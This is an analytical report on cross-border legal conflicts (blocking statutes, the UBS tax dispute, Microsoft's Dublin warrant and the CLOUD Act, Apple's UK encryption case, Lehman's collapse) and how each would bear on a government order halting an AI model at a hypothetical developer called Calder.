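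The court ruled, however, that a judge may not force a company to keep a contract if this would cause it disproportionate economic loss. In deciding this, the judge can consider whether the company asked the Commission for authorisation. The statute is therefore less strict than its wording suggests, and a group with half its revenue in the United States has a serious argument for complying with American law.

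### China's blocking rules

China first used its 2021 Blocking Rules in 2026. The rules let the commerce ministry prohibit compliance with foreign laws that improperly reach beyond their own borders. According to Caixin Global's *Inside China's Evolving Anti-Sanctions Playbook* (2026), Chinese companies must report such measures within 30 days, can apply for exemptions, and can sue for compensation if someone else's compliance harms them.

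On 2 May 2026 the ministry ordered people and companies in China not to comply with American sanctions against five Chinese refineries accused of trading with Iran. The order also covers Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies and foreign nationals in China (Debevoise, *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations*, 2026). An American parent that told its Shanghai subsidiary to stop dealing with one of the refineries would be asking local managers to break Chinese law.

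In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a broader instrument, Decree 835, which sets out how officials identify improper foreign measures and provides for countermeasures, prohibition orders and a "Malicious Entity List". CMS's *State Council Decree 835 countering unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction measures in practice* (2026) recounts that by the summer China had invoked it twice against EU investigations into foreign subsidies, so its use is not limited to American sanctions.

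### Would any of these laws cover an AI halt?

The EU blocking statute would not cover a halt order today, because its annex doesn't list American export controls or any AI law. The Commission can add foreign laws to the annex, as it did in 2018 after the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal. But the European Parliament and the member states have time to object, so a halt could be over before the annex changed.

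Britain could act faster because the 1980 Act has no fixed list. Ministers can use it against any foreign measure for regulating international trade if the measure affects business outside that country and threatens British trading interests. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would probably qualify if it harmed British companies, since export controls are trade measures. An order under the FRONTIER Act to stop developing a model would be a harder case, because its purpose would be safety. Ministers would have to argue that an order reaching Calder Research in London still regulates international trade.

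China's 2021 rules focus on foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). They are a poor fit for an American order requiring a Shanghai subsidiary to stop its own research. Decree 835 is a better fit, and an American halt that claimed to bind a developer's foreign affiliates is the kind of measure Beijing objects to. Chinese officials might not want to defend a model that American officials considered dangerous, however.

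Even if a blocking law applied, it might not keep the model running. A ban on obeying a foreign order still leaves a company free to stop for reasons of its own. Telekom would have struggled to find an independent reason for cutting off Bank Melli's phones, but a developer told that its model might help someone make a biological weapon has an obvious one. Calder Research's directors could read the American evidence, decide that the danger was real and stop the work on their own judgment. They would need to record their reasons at the time, since a court might later ask them to prove that they hadn't simply done what Washington wanted. (Whether Calder would still owe its customers money is a question of contract law.)

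A government that wanted the model to keep running would do better to order the service to continue, as France did with the compressors. American courts would probably also take such an order more seriously than a ban on complying with the halt. In *Aérospatiale* the Supreme Court treated the French blocking statute only as evidence of France's interests, and quoted the American Law Institute's view that such statutes need not get the same deference as ordinary substantive law. A Norwegian law requiring hospitals' suppliers to maintain essential services, passed before the American halt, would give Calder a much better defence than a decree forbidding it to obey the halt.

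## How did the US and Switzerland settle the UBS conflict?

The two governments settled the conflict by negotiation in August 2009. Switzerland agreed to process an American request for information on about 4,450 accounts at UBS, its largest bank, and the United States dropped a lawsuit demanding information on about 52,000. No American judge ruled on whether UBS had to break Swiss law. Swiss courts twice ruled against the Swiss authorities, and the Swiss parliament then approved a treaty that allowed the handover.

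### The bind

In 2000 UBS bought an American broker and agreed to report certain income of its American clients to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Some of its managers and bankers helped clients avoid this reporting by moving their money into accounts held by sham companies. In 2004 alone, Swiss bankers allegedly made about 3,800 trips to the United States to discuss clients' accounts (U.S. Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*).

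On 1 July 2008 a federal judge in Miami let the IRS serve UBS with a "John Doe" summons, a demand for information about taxpayers whose names the IRS does not know (U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Judge Approves IRS Summons for UBS Swiss Bank Account Records* (2008)). The IRS wanted records of up to 52,000 accounts, which it believed held nearly $15 billion.

Complying would have been a crime in Switzerland. Under the Banking Act, disclosing a client's secrets carried a sentence of up to three years in prison. The Criminal Code had similar penalties for giving business secrets to a foreign authority and for gathering evidence on a foreign state's behalf without permission. The Swiss government later told the American court that there had been 48 convictions under the Banking Act provision since 1993, and 55 under the two Criminal Code provisions since 1984. These figures mattered because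 American judges consider how likely the foreign punishment is.

The IRS could also request bank records under a 1996 tax treaty, but Switzerland would release them only for "tax fraud or the like". Switzerland did not consider it fraud when an American simply left an account off a tax return. The IRS had been making about three treaty requests a year.

### The files go to the embassy

UBS was too weak to fight the United States, having run so short of cash in October 2008 that the Swiss government and central bank had to rescue it. On 8 December American prosecutors told the bank that they would begin the process of indicting it unless they received client data quickly. A week later American officials told the Swiss government that the treaty procedure was taking too long, according to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *2C_127/2010* (2011). The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, asked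 the banking regulator to do whatever was necessary to prevent unilateral American action.

On 17 February 2009 the American prosecutors threatened to charge UBS immediately. The next day the Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered the bank to surrender 285 files on 255 clients, and the American embassy had them that evening. UBS also signed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which it admitted helping clients defraud the United States, paid $780 million and agreed to leave the cross-border business with American clients. The prosecutors filed a charge but suspended it for at least 18 months, on condition that UBS kept to the agreement.

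FINMA's order freed UBS from choosing between the two countries' laws, because the Swiss government now required what the Americans wanted. But many clients had been contesting the release of their files through the treaty procedure, and FINMA gave them no hearing. Three offshore companies among them sued and called the handover a "Nacht- und Nebelaktion", an operation under cover of darkness.

FINMA (2009) said a criminal charge could damage UBS's liquidity and "ultimately put its existence at risk". The US government does not appear to have threatened UBS's American banking licence directly. A conviction might have led American regulators to review the licence, but depositors and lenders would probably have fled long before then.

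### The demand for 52,000 accounts

Under the February agreement, the IRS would ask a court to enforce the summons, and UBS might breach the agreement if it defied the court's order. UBS could therefore lose its protection from prosecution by obeying Swiss law. The IRS sued to enforce the summons the day after the agreement.

UBS (2009) argued that it knew of no American court that had ever enforced a John Doe summons when compliance meant committing a crime abroad. The bank had already handed over records it kept in the United States, and it called the dispute over the rest "an issue for diplomats, not litigators".

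The IRS replied that Swiss courts would excuse UBS for acting under an American court's order. The Swiss government disagreed and cited a recent case from Basel. In that case, a man had given protected information to German authorities to avoid a longer stay in a German prison. The Swiss court accepted that the Germans had put him under considerable pressure but upheld his sentence.

The IRS also argued that Swiss secrecy deserved less respect because UBS had used it to help people evade tax. Switzerland answered that courts owe comity to countries, so a bank's misconduct could not reduce it. Both arguments have some force. The clients had rights under Swiss law regardless of what their bankers had done, but Switzerland was asking an American judge to protect a system that UBS had admitted abusing.

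On 1 July 2009 the Federal Council authorised the Swiss justice ministry to forbid UBS to comply. If necessary, the ministry could also seize documents or restrict the bank's access to its own computer systems. A week later the Government of Switzerland (2009) told the Miami court that it was ready to take "effective control" of the data.

If Switzerland seized the UBS data, the bank could say that it was unable to comply with the American order, which is a stronger defence than fear of punishment in Switzerland. American judges use civil contempt fines to make people obey orders, so they cannot properly fine someone who is unable to obey. Switzerland had confiscated documents once before, in the 1980s, when American prosecutors wanted records from the commodities trader Marc Rich's company. An American appeals court did not decide which country's law should prevail, because the company had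 promised not to rely on Swiss law, but it sent the case back for a hearing on whether Switzerland had the missing papers.

The judge, Alan Gold, responded by asking the Justice Department whether it would want him to seize UBS's American assets or put them into receivership under a court-appointed manager (Swissinfo's *Judge asks Washington to respond in UBS case*). The department said it was premature to discuss whether UBS would be able to comply. Gold probably could not have punished UBS for failing to do something Switzerland had made impossible, but the bank had needed a rescue nine months earlier and would not have wanted to take that risk.

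On 12 July, the day before the hearing, the American government and UBS asked Gold to postpone it. He postponed it three times while the American and Swiss governments talked.

### The August agreement

The governments signed their settlement on 19 August. Under the *Agreement between the United States of America and the Swiss Confederation*, the IRS would make a new treaty request covering about 4,450 accounts. Swiss tax officials would decide the first 500 cases within 90 days and the rest within 360. The United States would drop its lawsuit immediately and withdraw the summons in stages as information arrived.

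The agreed number was less than 9% of the original demand, yet the IRS (2009) said it would receive "substantially all of the accounts that it was interested in". It also expected to learn of more accounts from Americans who came forward voluntarily. The United States agreed to withdraw the summons early if it obtained details of 10,000 accounts from any source, including the account holders themselves. The governments agreed to keep the criteria for choosing accounts secret for at least 90 days. Clients could not at first tell whether they were on the list, which probably encouraged many of them to come forward.

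Switzerland got the procedure it wanted. Client data would leave the country through a treaty, after a Swiss official made a decision that the client could challenge in a Swiss court. The agreement also protected UBS. If the results fell well short, either government could take "proportionate rebalancing measures", but these could not impose any financial or new non-financial obligations on the bank.

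### Swiss judges object

The Swiss Federal Administrative Court nearly undid both handovers in January 2010. On 5 January it held that FINMA had acted unlawfully in February 2009 and should have referred the decision to the Federal Council (FINMA, *Comment on the Federal Administrative Court ruling*, 2010).

On 21 January the court ruled for a UBS client who was fighting disclosure under the August agreement. The government had signed that agreement without parliament's approval, so the judges treated it as an understanding about how to apply the 1996 treaty. The agreement could not extend the treaty to clients who had evaded tax, even on a large scale, without committing fraud. The government thought the ruling would exclude about 4,200 cases and leave only 250, and it warned that the United States might revive its lawsuit (Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Federal Council Aims to Execute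 UBS Agreement with USA*).

The Federal Council chose to change the law by signing a revised agreement with the United States on 31 March, which parliament approved on 17 June. In July the same court upheld the handover of a client's data. The court said that Switzerland should apply the approved treaty even if the treaty breached the Swiss constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights, according to Swissinfo's *Federal court backs UBS data handover*. The IRS withdrew the last of the summons on 15 November 2010, after Switzerland had delivered most of the files.

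In July 2011, more than two years after the files went to the United States, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court also reversed the first January ruling. It agreed that the Banking Act did not allow FINMA to lift bank secrecy. But it found the transfer lawful because FINMA had acted with the Federal Council's consent, and Swiss authorities may act without a specific statute to avert a serious and imminent danger.

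Swiss law therefore determined how the data could leave the country, and it required the government to get parliament's approval. UBS avoided trial through bargaining, which also settled how many accounts the IRS would get and when. Under American law, UBS faced a summons and a hearing date that pushed both sides to settle, but Gold never had to decide which country's interests mattered more.

### What happened to other Swiss banks

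American prosecutors soon showed that they could also reach banks with no American branch. Wegelin, a private bank, had no offices outside Switzerland, but it made dollar payments through an account at UBS in Connecticut. In 2012 the United States indicted Wegelin and seized more than $16 million from that account. Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed. The Justice Department also sought a summons to identify taxpayers whose banks had used the account (U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing of Ex Parte Petition for Leave to Serve*).

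In August 2013 the department offered a general settlement to Swiss banks that were not already under criminal investigation. A bank could avoid prosecution by describing its American business in detail and paying a penalty of up to 50% of the value of its undeclared American accounts. The Swiss parliament had refused to pass an emergency law for the scheme, so the government gave banks individual permits to cooperate. Eighty banks signed agreements in 2015 and 2016 and paid more than $1.3 billion. They supplied account details without clients' names, and the IRS could then request the names through the treaty.

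Routine reporting gradually replaced these confrontations. A 2010 American law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, imposed a 30% tax on certain American payments to foreign banks that did not report their American clients. Switzerland's agreement to apply the law took effect in 2014, and its banks' first reports were due the following year. In 2024 the two governments agreed to move to an automatic exchange between their tax authorities. Switzerland began exchanging account data with dozens of other countries in 2018, under an international standard that the United States has not adopted.

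The United States moved more slowly when it had to change its own commitments. In the August 2009 agreement, both governments promised to seek prompt ratification of a revised tax treaty that would cover ordinary evasion. They signed the treaty that September, but the US Senate did not approve it until 2019. The IRS also continued to use summonses, and in 2016 it asked a court to make UBS produce records from Singapore (Tax Notes' *Court Asked to Enforce IRS Summons for Singapore Bank Records* (2016)).

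### Would this work for an AI halt?

Suppose Calder's parent company were in Zurich, most of its customers were American, and the United States ordered it to shut down a model that Swiss law required it to keep running for hospitals. As with UBS, the country with the larger market would be demanding something that the company's home state forbids.

The biggest difference is time. The IRS waited more than two years for its last files, which were still useful when they arrived. Even the emergency handover came ten weeks after the first threat of indictment. Calder could finish a training run in ten weeks, and a model attacking other computers could do enormous damage in a day.

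Delay would also affect a halt dispute differently. While Gold postponed his hearings, the data stayed in Switzerland and the IRS could still get it later. If a judge postponed a hearing on a halt order, the model would be either running or halted in the meantime, so one government would be getting what it wanted. The governments would need to agree on a temporary arrangement before they could negotiate a permanent one.

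A temporary halt may be easier to accept than handing over client names, though. Switzerland could not take back a name once the IRS had it, whereas Calder could restart its model from saved weights if the danger turned out not to be real. That is a good reason to halt first and argue afterwards, provided the hospitals have another way to work.

The US would have considerable leverage over such a company. Calder would depend on American customers and probably on American chips, and the Wegelin case suggests that closing its American office would not protect it. (Google DeepMind is even more exposed because its parent is American.) But Calder has no depositors who would withdraw their money if it were indicted, and cutting off its supply of new chips would not stop a model that is already running. Criminal penalties for executives might work faster. Anthropic withdrew its models within hours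 in June 2026, but it was obeying its home government, and no other government had ordered it to continue.

Switzerland's plan to seize the UBS data would be less effective for a model. Swiss officials could take over a data centre in Zurich and lock Calder out, giving the company a good excuse for not shutting down that copy, but they could not protect a copy in Texas.

The 1996 tax treaty gave the US and Switzerland officials, procedures and a legal category to negotiate over, but they still needed a year and a vote in the Swiss parliament to make their deal work. They have no comparable treaty for AI halts. If governments wrote one, they could adapt the clause that protected UBS and promise not to punish a developer that stops its model while they negotiate.

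## Does control from headquarters extend to data and models held abroad?

Control from headquarters does extend to customers' data held abroad. Since 2018, American law has required email and cloud companies to hand over the customer data they control, whichever country it is in. Congress passed that rule after Microsoft spent more than four years resisting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. The rule doesn't cover a developer's own model weights or give officials the power to shut down a computer. But headquarters staff can often log in to a foreign server. That access matters more for models than for emails, because an administrator who can copy a file can usually delete it too.

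### The emails in Dublin

On 4 December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of an email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. The investigators served it on Microsoft at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States, but the emails were in a Dublin data centre run by a wholly owned subsidiary.

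Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin because it assigned each account to a data centre near where the user claimed to live, to make the service faster. It did not check the claim. After moving an account to Dublin, it deleted the emails from its American servers. According to the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), staff at some American offices could still use a database program to bring the emails to the United States without travelling to Ireland.

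Microsoft and the government disagreed about where the company would be acting if it complied with the warrant. The government said the warrant worked like a subpoena, whose recipient must produce documents it controls even if it keeps them abroad. An American appeals court had ruled this way against Marc Rich's company in 1983. On the government's view, Microsoft would be acting in the United States, where its staff would type the commands and hand over the results.

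Microsoft said a warrant authorises a search of a place, and American warrants normally do not apply abroad. If the company opened a customer's emails stored in Dublin on the government's behalf, it said, the search would take place in Dublin, wherever the employee was sitting.

The magistrate judge and a district judge both sided with the government. Microsoft then agreed to a finding of contempt so that it could appeal.

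In July 2016 three appeals judges ruled for Microsoft. The government was relying on the Stored Communications Act of 1986 and conceded that Congress had not written its warrant provisions to apply abroad. So the judges had to decide whether this use of the warrant was foreign or domestic. They reasoned that the Act mainly protects the privacy of communications, and that the invasion of privacy would take place in Dublin, where Microsoft would access the emails.

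The judges also distinguished a company's own records from material it holds for others. Their court had never used a subpoena to make a caretaker produce someone else's private material from abroad. That distinction would not help Calder Inc., the invented developer, because the company owns its model weights. Even under the reasoning that favoured Microsoft, American prosecutors could probably subpoena a copy of the weights from the Norwegian data centre.

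Lynch (2016), one of the three judges, agreed with the result only reluctantly. He called it "a very close case" and objected that the customer's protection depended on a business decision by Microsoft, which could move the emails back whenever it liked. He thought the customer's nationality should matter, though the court had not been told what it was. Ireland would have a much stronger complaint if the customer were Irish than if he were an American who had lied about where he lived and whose emails were available "at the push of a button in Redmond". Lynch urged Congress to write a better rule.

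His point is strong for emails, which Microsoft could move without the customer noticing, but weaker for a model that is being trained or used. A training run needs thousands of chips in a particular building, and a model that serves Norwegian hospitals matters more to Norway than a stored email does to Ireland. Judges who thought location was arbitrary in the Microsoft case might take it more seriously in Calder's.

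### Congress changes the rule

The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal on 27 February 2018. Ireland, Britain and the European Commission had filed briefs that supported neither side. Twenty-four days later the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, became law, and the government obtained a new warrant under it. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), issued that April, the justices declared the old dispute moot and vacated the 2016 judgment, so they never decided where a person acts when she controls a computer in another country.

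The CLOUD Act requires a provider to "preserve, backup, or disclose" customers' communications and records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are stored inside or outside the United States. The government still needs the warrant or other order that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires.

Control is harder to determine than possession or custody, which concern who holds the data. Some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain a document, while others, including those in New York, ask whether it can obtain the document in practice. Calder Inc. would meet either test for the weights in Norway, because it owns them and its staff can log in. Calder Research in London would meet only the practical test, and only until the parent revoked its scientists' logins.

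### When foreign law forbids disclosure

The CLOUD Act also lets providers object when disclosure would break another country's law. A provider normally has 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or change a demand for the contents of communications. It must reasonably believe that the customer is not a "United States person" (broadly, a citizen or permanent resident) and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".

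A qualifying government is one that has an executive agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers similar rights to object. The judge can grant the request only after finding that disclosure would break that government's law, that the customer is foreign and that the interests of justice favour granting it. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lists what the judge should weigh, including both governments' interests, the likely penalties for the provider and its employees, and whether investigators could get the information in a less harmful way.

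This procedure resembles the comity test from *Aérospatiale*, but far fewer companies can use it. If Norway had no executive agreement, Calder could not use it for a customer in Oslo and would have to make the ordinary comity argument.

Congress adopted part of Lynch's suggestion, since nationality now affects who can object. But it gave the government broad reach as the general rule and made the exception narrow.

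The executive agreements deal with the conflict more directly. American law generally forbids providers to give the contents of customers' communications to foreign governments, so a British order could leave an American company unable to obey both countries' laws. An agreement lifts the American ban for the orders it covers. Britain signed the first agreement in 2019, and it took effect in October 2022. British police can now send certain orders in serious criminal cases straight to American providers, and American investigators can do the same with British providers. They no longer have to ask the other government to collect the evidence, a process that often took months.

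The US Attorney General must review each foreign government's eligibility every five years, and the arrangement lapses unless renewed. In its findings for the Act, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), Congress described such agreements as a way to resolve conflicting legal duties between countries that share a commitment to the rule of law and privacy.

Governments could use the same method for part of an AI halt. An agreement could relax American export rules in advance for named Norwegian inspectors, so that Calder could show them its weights without an emergency licence. The agreement would not resolve a disagreement over whether to halt the model.

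### Britain's demand to Apple

Britain has been trying to give Apple, an American company, instructions about a product it sells worldwide. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting encrypts a user's online backups so that Apple has no key. Under the standard setting, Apple keeps a key and can decrypt the data for the police. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that if a user has turned on the advanced setting, Apple can truthfully say it cannot carry out a warrant.

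In late 2024 the Home Secretary reportedly sent Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to be able to carry out later warrants. A notice can require the company to remove encryption it has applied, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it.

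The first notice reportedly covered the data of users outside Britain. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the advanced setting from British users and said it had "never built a backdoor or master key". President Trump and American lawmakers complained that the order would expose Americans' data. Apple also challenged the minister's powers before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government argued that naming the parties would damage national security, according to the April judgment in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025). The judges rejected that argument, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings*.

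Later in 2025 Britain dropped the broad demand and issued a new notice covering only users in Britain, according to the journalist Rimjhim Singh in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*. Apple challenged that notice too. The tribunal notified two campaign groups of the new complaint, and one of them, Liberty (2026), announced it on 4 August.

The tribunal has since publicly confirmed, again over the government's objections, that Apple received a notice. It has not yet decided whether Apple must comply. It kept some of its rulings sealed and does not expect to hear the main case before 2027, according to The News' *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*.

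Britain has had leverage over Apple mostly within Britain. Apple could withdraw the feature from British users and keep it everywhere else, and pressure from Apple's home government probably helped to narrow the demand. Britain would face the same problem if it ordered Calder to change its model worldwide. Calder could withdraw the model from Britain and leave the US government to contest the rest of the order.

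But the dispute also shows that a company can't necessarily escape an order by making itself unable to obey. Suppose Calder encrypted the Norwegian weights and gave the only key to staff in Oslo, so that it could tell American officials it had no access. Congress could respond as Britain did and require the company to get a key. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose a milder version of this requirement by making companies maintain the ability to shut their systems down.

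### Reaching a checkpoint in Norway

Calder Inc.'s administrators in Texas can log in to the Norwegian machines and end a training run. They can copy the latest checkpoint to Texas, which takes just under half an hour for a two-terabyte checkpoint on a connection of 10 gigabits a second. They can also delete the checkpoint, or lock it by withdrawing the encryption key. Locking leaves the files in Norway but makes them unreadable there until somebody restores the key.

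American officials would need Norway's consent to log in and do these things themselves, so Calder's employees would have to carry out a halt order. The administrators can do so without the directors in London.

Remote control has physical limits, though. Someone in the Norwegian building can unplug the network cable, and the machines may keep running without a connection to Texas. Calder's administrators can also delete only the copies they know about and can reach. They can't erase a backup drive in a locked cupboard or a copy that someone has already given to another company.

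The CLOUD Act would not help American officials much, because Calder could comply with every demand under it and leave the model running. The government could demand only that somebody preserve, back up or disclose files. The Act might require Calder to hand over its customers' conversations with the model, because it covers companies that offer the public computer processing over a network. But Calder's weights are its own property, not a customer's records. They might be covered if Calder stored them with an American cloud company, because Calder would then be the customer.

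To stop the model, Washington would need a different power, such as those in the pending House bills. Congress could borrow the 2018 wording and order a developer to halt every copy of a model in its possession, custody or control, wherever it is. That would answer the argument that won Microsoft its appeal, because the statute would expressly apply abroad. Such a law would also depend less on its definition of an affiliate, which is a weak point in the FRONTIER Act, because Calder Inc. would have to stop any subsidiary's copy it could reach.

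### If Norway orders the weights preserved

Suppose the United States orders Calder Inc. to delete every copy of a dangerous model, and Norway orders it to preserve the copy in its Norwegian data centre as evidence. An administrator in Texas could delete the Norwegian copy in seconds, but doing so would violate Norway's order.

Calder's defence under section 441 of the Restatement, the rule on foreign compulsion, depends on where the deletion happens. Under the government's argument in the Microsoft case, it happens in Texas, where the administrator acts, and section 441 gives Calder little help. Under the appeals court's reasoning, it probably happens in Norway, where the files are, and Calder has a good defence. The Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's judgment without settling the question. Norway would surely treat the deletion as a crime on its own territory whatever an American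 judge decided, so Calder would still face a Norwegian penalty.

Calder could avoid most of this trouble by locking the checkpoint, which would keep the model off, as the Americans wanted, while preserving the evidence, as Norway wanted. American officials might well accept that, since the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the weights.

American data law already separates preserving data from disclosing it. An investigator can ask a provider to keep records for 90 days while seeking a court order, and can renew the request for another 90. If the provider then objects under the CLOUD Act that disclosure would break foreign law, it must preserve the data but normally doesn't have to hand it over until the judge decides. A halt statute could similarly let a developer lock a disputed copy of a model, without deleting it, until a court had heard from both governments.

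Locking the checkpoint would not satisfy Norway if it wanted a copy that its experts could run. Norway might then order Calder to hand over the key, while the United States forbade Calder to share it. Calder could not obey both, but the checkpoint would stay locked while the governments argued. The lock offers less protection if Norwegian police seize the machines while the model is running. Weights in use are usually readable in the computer's memory, so a skilled team might be able to copy them without the key. An American official who wanted to prevent this would need Calder to stop the run before the police arrived.

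## What did Lehman's collapse show about local regulators and a global firm?

Local regulators protected their own residents first, and Lehman's foreign subsidiaries could barely function without the parent. When Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, its main European company had no cash of its own and relied on computer systems run from the United States and India. Regulators in Germany and Japan froze assets in their countries the same day. The European company paid its creditors in full, but its insolvency lasted 17 years.

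An AI developer's foreign subsidiary would have a similar weakness, although it would miss logins and engineers before it missed cash.

### One business, 2,985 companies

Lehman consisted of 2,985 legal entities in some 50 countries, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010). Lehman did not run these entities as separate businesses, and one could make a trade that another recorded in its books.

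Lehman Brothers International (Europe), or LBIE, was the group's main trading company in Europe. It was a British company with a British regulator and more than $450 billion of assets in late 2007. But most of its staff were on loan from another Lehman company, and LBIE did not control its own bank accounts. The American parent collected the group's cash centrally, then sent each company what it needed during the trading day. This let the group use spare money from one country in another, but it also made LBIE depend on New York for cash every day.

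### London without New York

*Witness Statement of Steven Anthony Pearson* (Pearson, 2008) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Pearson was a partner at the accounting firm PwC and one of LBIE's four administrators, the insolvency specialists who take over a failing British company from its directors.

The directors of Lehman's UK arm first met PwC on the afternoon of Sunday 14 September, while Lehman's managers still hoped to find a buyer. At 11 pm the New York parent told them it would send no more cash. A judge appointed PwC partners as administrators at 7:56 the next morning. The administrators had no money, so they spent their first two days arranging a loan to pay September's wages. They also had to open accounts at the Bank of England, because a commercial bank might have kept any deposit to cover what Lehman owed it.

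The administrators then found that about $8.2 billion had apparently left London for other Lehman companies before the collapse. They sued to recover $8 billion from New York, as Risk.net reported in *PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal*. The transfers may have been just the usual collection of cash, but this time nobody sent the money back.

Nobody had reliably updated the electronic records of Lehman Brothers International (Europe), or LBIE, since 11 September. About 142,000 trades had failed, and staff had to correct the records for them. Details of hedge funds' holdings were spread over eight systems. On 19 September a New York judge approved the sale of Lehman's American business to Barclays, a British bank, although LBIE's administrators had sent lawyers to raise concerns about technology and intellectual property. The sale gave Barclays many of the systems that LBIE used.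 The administrators took until 2011 to reduce their dependence on other firms' technology, and doing so saved them over $200 million a year, according to PwC's *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration)*.

The administrators needed people who understood the trades, but competitors were offering those people jobs, "often aggressively" in Pearson's words. Only a few employees knew how to use some of the document systems. On 23 September the administrators agreed to sell the European investment banking and equities business to Nomura, a Japanese bank, which took on about 2,500 people. The sale preserved jobs and saved money.

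LBIE owned shares to offset the risk of its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). When LBIE failed, many customers cancelled the derivatives, leaving it with shares that no longer offset anything. Exchanges had suspended its membership, so it could not sell most of these shares itself. The administrators took three or four days to hire other brokers to sell them, while prices swung wildly.

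### Each country looks after its own

Lehman's German bank held $1 billion of cash for LBIE's clients. On 15 September the German regulator, BaFin, imposed a moratorium on the bank. This helped the bank's creditors by stopping anyone from withdrawing its money, but LBIE's clients couldn't get their cash. The same day, Japan's regulator stopped Lehman from removing assets from its Japanese unit.

The American authorities favoured their own unit too. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent money to Lehman's American brokerage, which stayed open long enough to sell much of its business to Barclays. LBIE received no such help. The Basel Committee cites the two companies as evidence that an orderly closure needs a source of cash.

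Regulators did what their laws required and their voters expected. BaFin, the German regulator, was responsible for Lehman's German bank and had no reason to trust that money sent abroad would come back.

### Seventeen years of separate insolvencies

At least 75 separate Lehman insolvency proceedings were under way around the world by 2009, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. In May that year, representatives of Lehman companies in the United States, Germany, Hong Kong and four other places signed a nonbinding protocol stating their intention to cooperate.

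LBIE's administrators refused to sign the protocol, although the British companies held around a third of the group's assets. Tony Lomas, the lead administrator, called it "unnecessary, insufficiently tailored and unacceptably burdensome", according to City A.M.'s *PwC in fight with US firms over Lehman*. He expected it to raise other Lehman companies' hopes of getting information from London and so cause disputes. His duty was to LBIE's creditors, and the other Lehman companies were often claiming the same money.

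LBIE's administrators negotiated with one affiliate at a time. In early 2013 they signed a settlement with the American brokerage that they expected to bring in about $9.1 billion. Another affiliate cut its claim against LBIE from about $8.4 billion to $0.5 billion. The bargaining worked, but it took more than four years.

LBIE's ordinary creditors received their first payment, about 25% of what they were owed, in November 2012. By 2014 they had recovered the full amount, and later payments added interest. A judge ended the administration in 2025, after it had brought in £27.8 billion, according to Octus' *Lehman Brothers Europe Closes 17-Year Chapter as Court Ends Historic Administration* (2025). Three other British Lehman companies were still in administration at that point.

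The American parent's creditors did much worse. *The failure resolution of Lehman Brothers* (Fleming and Sarkar, 2013) puts their recovery at 28%, low compared with similar firms, and partly blames poor bankruptcy planning. They still recovered more than many people had feared, since a month after the bankruptcy Lehman's bond price implied a recovery of only 9% (Denison, Fleming and Sarkar, 2019, *Creditor Recovery in Lehman's Bankruptcy*).

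LBIE's full repayment suggests that it failed mainly because cash stopped coming in, though the market recovery after 2008 and the settlements also helped it repay. With its own cash and bank accounts, it might have closed in a more orderly way. Some hedge funds that couldn't reach their assets in September 2008 told the administrators that the delay might destroy them, and a payment in 2012 would have come too late for those funds.

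### Britain freezes an Icelandic bank

Three weeks after Lehman failed, Britain showed how quickly a host state can act. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, took deposits from British savers through a branch that traded as Icesave. Iceland's authorities took control of the bank on 7 October and guaranteed deposits in its Icelandic branches, but not in those abroad.

At 10:00 the next morning, the British Treasury made an order freezing Landsbanki's funds. It took effect at 10:10 and reached Parliament at noon, according to HM Treasury's *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008). Ministers normally give Parliament 21 days' notice of such orders, but they feared the assets would be gone by then. The freeze covered nearly $4 billion, according to JURIST's *UK Treasury invokes anti-terrorism law to protect investors in Iceland bank* (2008).

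The power came from the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, though nobody accused Landsbanki of terrorism. The Act also lets the Treasury freeze funds if it reasonably believes that a foreign government or foreign resident has harmed the British economy or is likely to, and the order can bind British nationals anywhere in the world (HM Treasury, *Explanatory Memorandum to the Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008*, 2008). Iceland called the freeze "wrongful and unjustified" but conceded that a High Court challenge had little chance of success, according to Fastcase's *Britain Allowed To Freeze Billions In Assets To Combat Detriment To Economy*.

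The Treasury had argued that Iceland was breaking European law by discriminating against foreign savers. In 2013 the EFTA Court, which applies European market rules to Iceland, dismissed a case over the unpaid guarantees, but Britain had already revoked the order in 2009. A government that freezes assets first can get most of what it wants before any court examines its reasons.

British action also hurt people outside Britain and Iceland. That same day, 8 October, Britain closed the London subsidiary of Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, and moved many of its British savers' accounts to ING Direct. The subsidiary owned a bank on the Isle of Man, a self-governing island, and that bank had placed roughly half its assets with the London company. More than £590 million of the island bank's assets ended up frozen in Britain, and the island's government had to announce up to £150 million to compensate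 savers.

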